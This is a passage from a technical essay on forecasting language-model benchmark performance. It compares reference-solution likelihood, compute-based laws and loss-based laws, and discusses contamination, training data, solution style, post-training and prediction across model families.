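One argument for using reference likelihood is that many useful predictions concern models that are already at least partly trained. For example, a developer who has just finished training a model may want to know its pass-at-10,000 on a set of hard problems. With a stable likelihood law fitted to small models, the developer can estimate this by running the new model once over the reference solutions, instead of sampling thousands of attempts per problem.

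Avoiding sampling saves a lot of compute. By the corrected estimate, sampling GSM8K for the Pythia study took about 8,100 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $11,000 at the lowest A100 price that Schaeffer and colleagues list. Patel and colleagues needed about two hours to generate one set of answers to a 100-problem benchmark, but less than five minutes to compute their proxy metrics.

This is a good use for the stability found on GSM8K. The likelihood doesn't have to be predicted, which removes the error that the first stage would add. A developer can also apply the law to checkpoints during a long run and sample heavily only when the estimate changes unexpectedly. Developers should use the estimate to choose where to sample, not as a replacement for sampling, because training on the reference solutions would inflate it.

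A partly trained model is an intermediate case, because the developer can measure its likelihood today but still has to extrapolate to the end of the run. The 4-fold result on OLMo-3-7B suggests that this extrapolation can work over a short distance, and the developer already has the checkpoints it requires. But it can't help the developer decide whether to start the run, because those checkpoints don't exist until training is under way.

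### What outsiders can know

For an analyst outside the company, reference-solution likelihood can be easier to obtain than the number of training tokens, because the analyst can measure it on a downloaded model even when the company hasn't disclosed the token count.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (C) | Reference likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and fully documented, such as Pythia | Published | Published | About 6ND | Measurable |
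| Open weights, undisclosed training data | Countable | Unknown | Rough estimate | Measurable |
| Closed, available as a service | Usually unknown | Usually unknown | Rough estimate | Rarely measurable |
| Not yet trained | Unknown | Unknown | Guess from plans | Does not exist |

Closed models are the hardest to study. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave neither the model's size nor its training compute, and plotted the compute of smaller models only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Measuring reference likelihood requires the probability of every token in a text the analyst supplies, and commercial services generally don't provide those probabilities. A closed model can still write the reference solutions for testing other models, since the method of Patel and colleagues needs only the text of those solutions.

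That leaves compute, which organizations such as Epoch AI estimate for models whose developers don't disclose it. A compute law's predictions are fairly insensitive to errors in C. On GSM8K, the exponent was 0.121 for one attempt, so if an analyst's estimate of C is too low by a factor of three, the predicted error above E is about 14 percent too high. At 10,000 attempts, where the exponent was 0.375, the same mistake makes it 51 percent too high. The analyst would also need coefficients that suit the model, and the small training runs that could supply them belong to the developer.

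When the weights are public, likelihood is easy to measure but hard to interpret across model families. Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Loss on web text reached an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation, and the weighted loss from rBridge reached 0.33. The plain loss on expert solutions, which is closest to reference likelihood, had a correlation of only 0.27 in the expected direction on MMLU-Pro, the one benchmark for which they report it.

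van Adrichem and colleagues found much the same among models that hardly ever succeed. On a similar scale, ranking seven such models by their loss on reference solutions agreed with the true order at 0.33 on AIME and at −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly worse than chance.

Patel and colleagues did much better with a weighted combination of their 80 proxy metrics, which reached an average correlation of 0.81. They learned the weights from the models' scores on four of the benchmarks and tested the ranking on the other two. An outsider would therefore first need benchmark results for many comparable models. The test was also easier than ranking entirely new models, because each ranking included the 60 percent of models whose scores had helped set the weights. When they learned the weights from only one benchmark, the correlation fell to between about 0.36 and 0.70.

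## Whether a fitted law holds for other data and other models

A forecaster who applies a fitted law to new models assumes that everything the covariate omits has stayed the same. For training compute (C), and for parameters (N) and tokens (D), the main omission is the content of the training data. Reference likelihood also depends on whether the solutions were in the model's training data and whether the model's phrasing would match the benchmark's. The Pythia study fitted all three laws to base models, which lack the further training that developers give to nearly every model they release.

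### Equal compute with different data

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the architecture of InternLM2.5, an open model family. Both series used the same sources of web text, code and mathematics, but in different proportions. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. A law in training compute (C) can't fit both series with one set of coefficients, and using parameters (N) and tokens (D) instead wouldn't help.

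Loss on general text could be used instead because it depends on the training data, but it doesn't fully determine benchmark scores. Ge and colleagues also compared open models and found that those with the same average loss could differ in their scores on MMLU and BBH.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for what determines the relation between one loss and another. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and fitted

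L_test = K·(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

where L_val is the loss on general text, L_test is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and the two E terms are the irreducible errors. They then changed one feature of the training at a time. New pretraining data moved the curve substantially. A new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or architecture moved it only slightly, and model size, context length and optimizer settings hardly moved it at all.

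The table shows some of their models, all with about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens. Llama is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and Mamba is a state-space model, a very different design. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages.

| Pretraining data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
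| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have almost the same N, D and C, and the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the correct answers differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, one of the five benchmarks, where the losses are 2.24 and 5.33. The gap is 0.16 without MMLU. The C4 model is better on HellaSwag and PIQA, so a single adjustment for "data quality" can't correct for a change of data.

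A developer can therefore change the architecture and probably keep the old relation between losses, but should refit it after changing the data.

### The choice of validation text

A law based on general loss also depends on the text used to measure that loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained. They compared the scores of models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. RedPajama looked like the better training data when they plotted the scores against loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they plotted the same scores against loss on code in 100 programming languages.

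The likely reason is that RedPajama includes a lot of code and C4 includes very little. A model trained on C4 needs more general ability to reach a given loss on code, so at equal code loss it does better on a test in English. Both plots are correct, but a developer choosing a dataset could reach different conclusions depending on which one they use. Reference likelihood avoids the choice of which text to measure loss on because the benchmark supplies the text.

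Lourie and colleagues also sorted the 46 tasks in Gadre's data by how the score changed as loss fell. Only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly along the expected curve, which is a straight line once loss is exponentiated. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy or showed no trend.

That figure doesn't mean forecasts fail 61 percent of the time. An S-shaped law might fit some of the sudden jumps. Gadre's largest models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have been too hard to show a trend yet. But when scores on a task rise and then fall, no smooth covariate will give a steady trend unless it reverses too.

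A task's trend can also depend on the experiment. Of the ten tasks in both Gadre's data and the DataDecide collection, Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed, even for models trained on C4. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments, where questions had fewer answer choices, but improved steadily in DataDecide. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models covered too narrow a range of loss.

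### Weighting the tokens

Average loss weights every token equally, although predicting "the" is little evidence of whether a model can reason. Ge and colleagues instead give each token a weight, sum the weighted losses into a capability score, and convert that score into accuracy with an S-shaped curve.

The method learns the weights from the benchmark results of existing models. A small language model processes 550 passages, mostly from the benchmarks, and a layer added on top gives each token a weight. The method fits the S-curve with the weights fixed, adjusts the weights to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. On BBH, it gave high weights to tokens that a model can predict only by working something out, such as who holds which ball after a series of swaps.

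Ge and colleagues learned the weights from smaller open models and tested them on larger ones. The table converts their squared errors into root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

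The weighting helps a great deal except on HellaSwag. The loss on correct answers, in the last column, predicts worst on all four benchmarks. This counts against reference likelihood, because that loss is the measure here most similar to it. Ge and colleagues think that the loss depends too much on each family's pretraining data for different families to fall on one curve.

Every large model in the test set had smaller relatives among the models used to set the weights, so the result doesn't show that the weights work for a new family. In a second experiment, Ge and colleagues predicted scores for one of their own series to within about 1 percentage point, but they had used early checkpoints from that series to help set the weights. Like reference likelihood, the method needs a measurement on the target model after training.

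*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead gives a neural network the probabilities of 256,000 separate tokens and the model's accuracy during the first 20 percent of training, and the network predicts the accuracy for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic (S-shaped) law in average loss, even though the logistic law received the true loss at each later checkpoint.

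A version of the network that used only the early accuracies, and no token probabilities, achieved about 90 percent of the improvement. Keeping the tokens separate added the remaining 10 percent. All the tasks were classification tasks, so the benefit for generated solutions is unknown.

The logistic laws' failure on new model families may matter more to a forecaster. Their errors were about four times as large on Pythia and on OLMo-Hybrid, which is not a pure transformer, as on new runs of the models used for the fit. Even given the target model's exact loss, a curve fitted to one group of models predicted another group's scores poorly.

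### Solutions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's solutions in the pretraining data, can improve reference likelihood without any gain in ability. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to clean web text. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so one copy made up about 0.2 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.02 percent of the largest's.

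Fitting the compute law to the loss on the reference solutions, separately for each number of copies, gave an irreducible error of 3.594 for clean data and 0.0347 for 316 copies. With a single copy, almost every model had a loss below 3.594, the loss that the law fitted to clean data predicts for a model with unlimited compute.

Within the experiment's range, one copy of the test set lowered the loss by more than any extra compute did. The fitted law also implies that one copy lowers the loss by more than infinite compute would, but this conclusion is less safe. It depends on the irreducible error, which is the coefficient that small models determine worst, and which was estimated here from five small models whose compute spans only two orders of magnitude. Larger models trained without the test set may well reach a loss below 3.594.

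Scores, by contrast, stayed near those of the clean models with up to about 10 copies of the test set in the training data, then jumped at around 100 copies, when the test set made up a fifth of the smallest model's data. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized the solutions.

Between 1 and 10 copies, then, the covariate improves and the pass rate hardly moves. In the invented reference-likelihood law used earlier, cutting −log(GoldProb) from 40 to 20 nats raises the predicted pass rate from 8 to 41 percent. If the cut came from light contamination, the true rate could still be 8 percent. (The clean models in this study solved almost no MATH problems, and larger models gained more from each copy, so a capable model might turn a few copies into a higher score.)

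Sampling at temperature 1 lowers accuracy more on long solutions than on short ones. Suppose a model has memorized a solution and gives each token a probability of 0.99. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token and reproduces the whole solution. At temperature 1, the setting in the Pythia study, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37 percent of the time and a 400-token solution only 2 percent of the time. With 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45 percent on short solutions and almost to zero on 400-token ones.

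Contamination also invalidates the law in N and D, which always predicts a lower loss with more tokens. Further training on fresh text raised heavily contaminated models' loss on the MATH solutions, because it weakened their memorization. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 copies and raised it for models with more, although it usually improved their predictions on altered problems. A contaminated model can therefore get better at mathematics while its reference likelihood gets worse.

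Benchmark contamination is a relatively small concern for the Pythia models. Their training data, The Pile, dates from 2020, and GSM8K and MATH came out in 2021, so the benchmark files can't have been in it, though some of MATH's competition problems may already have been online.

### Correct solutions in another style

A model can also score well on a benchmark but assign its reference solutions a low probability, because training shapes how the model writes solutions as well as its mathematical ability. It may define variables where the reference uses words, check each step, or start with a plan. These habits need not affect the pass rate, but each reference word to which the model assigns a low probability lowers the probability of the whole solution.

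The probability of a reference solution is the chance that the model writes in that solution's style, multiplied by the chance of that exact text given the style. Suppose two models are equally able and give the text the same probability once they adopt the style. If one always uses the style and the other uses it once in a million attempts, their log-likelihoods differ by ln(10^6), or 13.8 nats. The same invented law predicts that a model at 20 nats solves 41 percent of problems and a model at 33.8 nats only 14 percent, so it would badly underestimate the second model.

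Style varies little among models of one family trained on one dataset, so the fitted coefficients can absorb its effect, but they can't do this across families. This would help explain why loss on correct answers did so badly in the tests by Ge and colleagues, and why Patel and colleagues found that loss on expert solutions ranked reasoning models so poorly.

The MMLU losses of 2.24 and 5.33 may also reflect style more than ability. In the usual version of MMLU, the answer is a single letter. A model that gave A, B, C and D equal probability, and nothing else any, would have a loss of ln(4), or 1.39. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues used that version, both models had a higher loss than this, and the difference between them mostly reflects how much probability each gave to answering with a letter. No study has yet separated style from ability by rewriting the same reference solutions in several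 styles and refitting the likelihood law to each.

### Post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, hold conversations or reason at length. This post-training changes scores but leaves pretraining compute, N and D as they were. Ge and colleagues list benchmark scores for many open models before and after it, including these:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
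|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 73.8% | 87.3% | 70.3% | 70.7% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 61.3% | 75.4% | 64.9% | 64.8% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 34.9% | 29.6% | 47.1% | 45.4% |

A scaling law based on pretraining compute predicts the same score before and after. This prediction is nearly right for MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, but it is wrong by up to 14 points for GSM8K.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this variation by predicting the best score that developers can realistically reach. It uses thousands of post-trained models released between 2022 and 2026 to estimate the 98th percentile of scores at a given pretraining compute. This boundary follows an S-curve in log C. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83 percent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on the hardest problems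 in MATH.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary holds over time by fitting it to the models of one period and checking it on those of the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. This measure barely penalizes a boundary for being too high, since one set at a score of 100 percent would have every model below it and would also miss by only 2 points. They therefore report a second error measure that does penalize high boundaries, and it too was stable on those four benchmarks. They compared periods only where their compute ranges overlapped, so the test does not show whether the boundary extrapolates to more compute.

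MATH was the clearest exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. In a separate fit by size and date, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rises from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rises from 15 to 52 percent. Some of the increase comes from training small models on more tokens, but a law fitted to the early models would not have predicted the later models' scores.

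Contamination might explain part of the rise. Zhang and colleagues looked for it by comparing scores on the 2025 AIME competition with scores on MATH-500. Models released after the competition did slightly better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models). The check can't detect contamination of MATH-500 itself.

### Predicting across model families

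If the same compute yields different ability in different model families, a forecaster can predict general ability from compute, then predict the benchmark score from ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They apply principal component analysis to a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks, to find the few combinations of scores that account for most of the variation. The first component accounts for about 80 percent of the variation, so it can serve as a single measure of ability. Each family has its own conversion from compute to ability, and an S-curve then converts ability into a score on the benchmark of interest.

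The method requires no new training runs and can include post-trained models. But the forecaster has to test some models from a new family before estimating how efficiently that family uses compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out that coefficients for one existing family also don't account for later families' improvements in training methods.

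Pimpale and colleagues compared several predictors on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks. They adjusted compute for overtraining, fitted each law to older models and tested it on newer ones. When they used each predictor's actual value for the newer models, the first component had the lowest error, at 6.8 percentage points. Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, had an error of 8.0 points, compute 10.2 and release date 14.6.

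The component and Elo had the same advantage here as reference likelihood did in the Pythia backtests, because both came from the finished model. Pimpale and colleagues then removed this advantage by predicting the component and Elo from compute or release date. They tested these complete forecasts only on frontier models, meaning models that scored higher than any model with less compute or an earlier release date.

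| Intermediate step | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the two best forecasts here start from it. For the leading models, release date is a proxy for growing compute, better data and better post-training together. It works only while those keep improving at the same pace, and a developer can't use it to estimate what a larger budget would achieve. Pimpale and colleagues also warn that these forecast errors are noisy because there were few frontier models.

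They did not compare the predictors on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and forecast performance on those tasks only from release date through Elo. Their forecast for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 54 percent with a simple set of tools and 87 percent with the best available one. The gap reflects the choice of tools, which pretraining covariates also omit. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with their simple tools and 62 percent with the best public setup.

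### From Pythia to current reasoning models

Current reasoning models differ from Pythia in data, post-training and the amount of text they write before answering. The Pythia coefficients therefore shouldn't be used for them, and the ranking of the three laws may not hold for them either.

The choice of benchmarks makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the post-trained boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the hardest MATH problems. A base model's score on tests like GSM8K and MATH is therefore least informative about the released model. Reference likelihood has a further problem because a model that reasons at length before answering writes nothing like the short solutions supplied with either benchmark.

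The compute law is the most likely to be useful again after refitting. Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less, while the post-trained boundary rose much more consistently with compute. A developer could give every small model the same post-training as the planned model and fit the law to the results, but the small models would have to be large enough to benefit. Qwen1.5-1.8B lost 5 points on GSM8K after post-training, and a trend that started with models like that would mix the effect of scale with the effect of reaching the size at which post-training starts to help.
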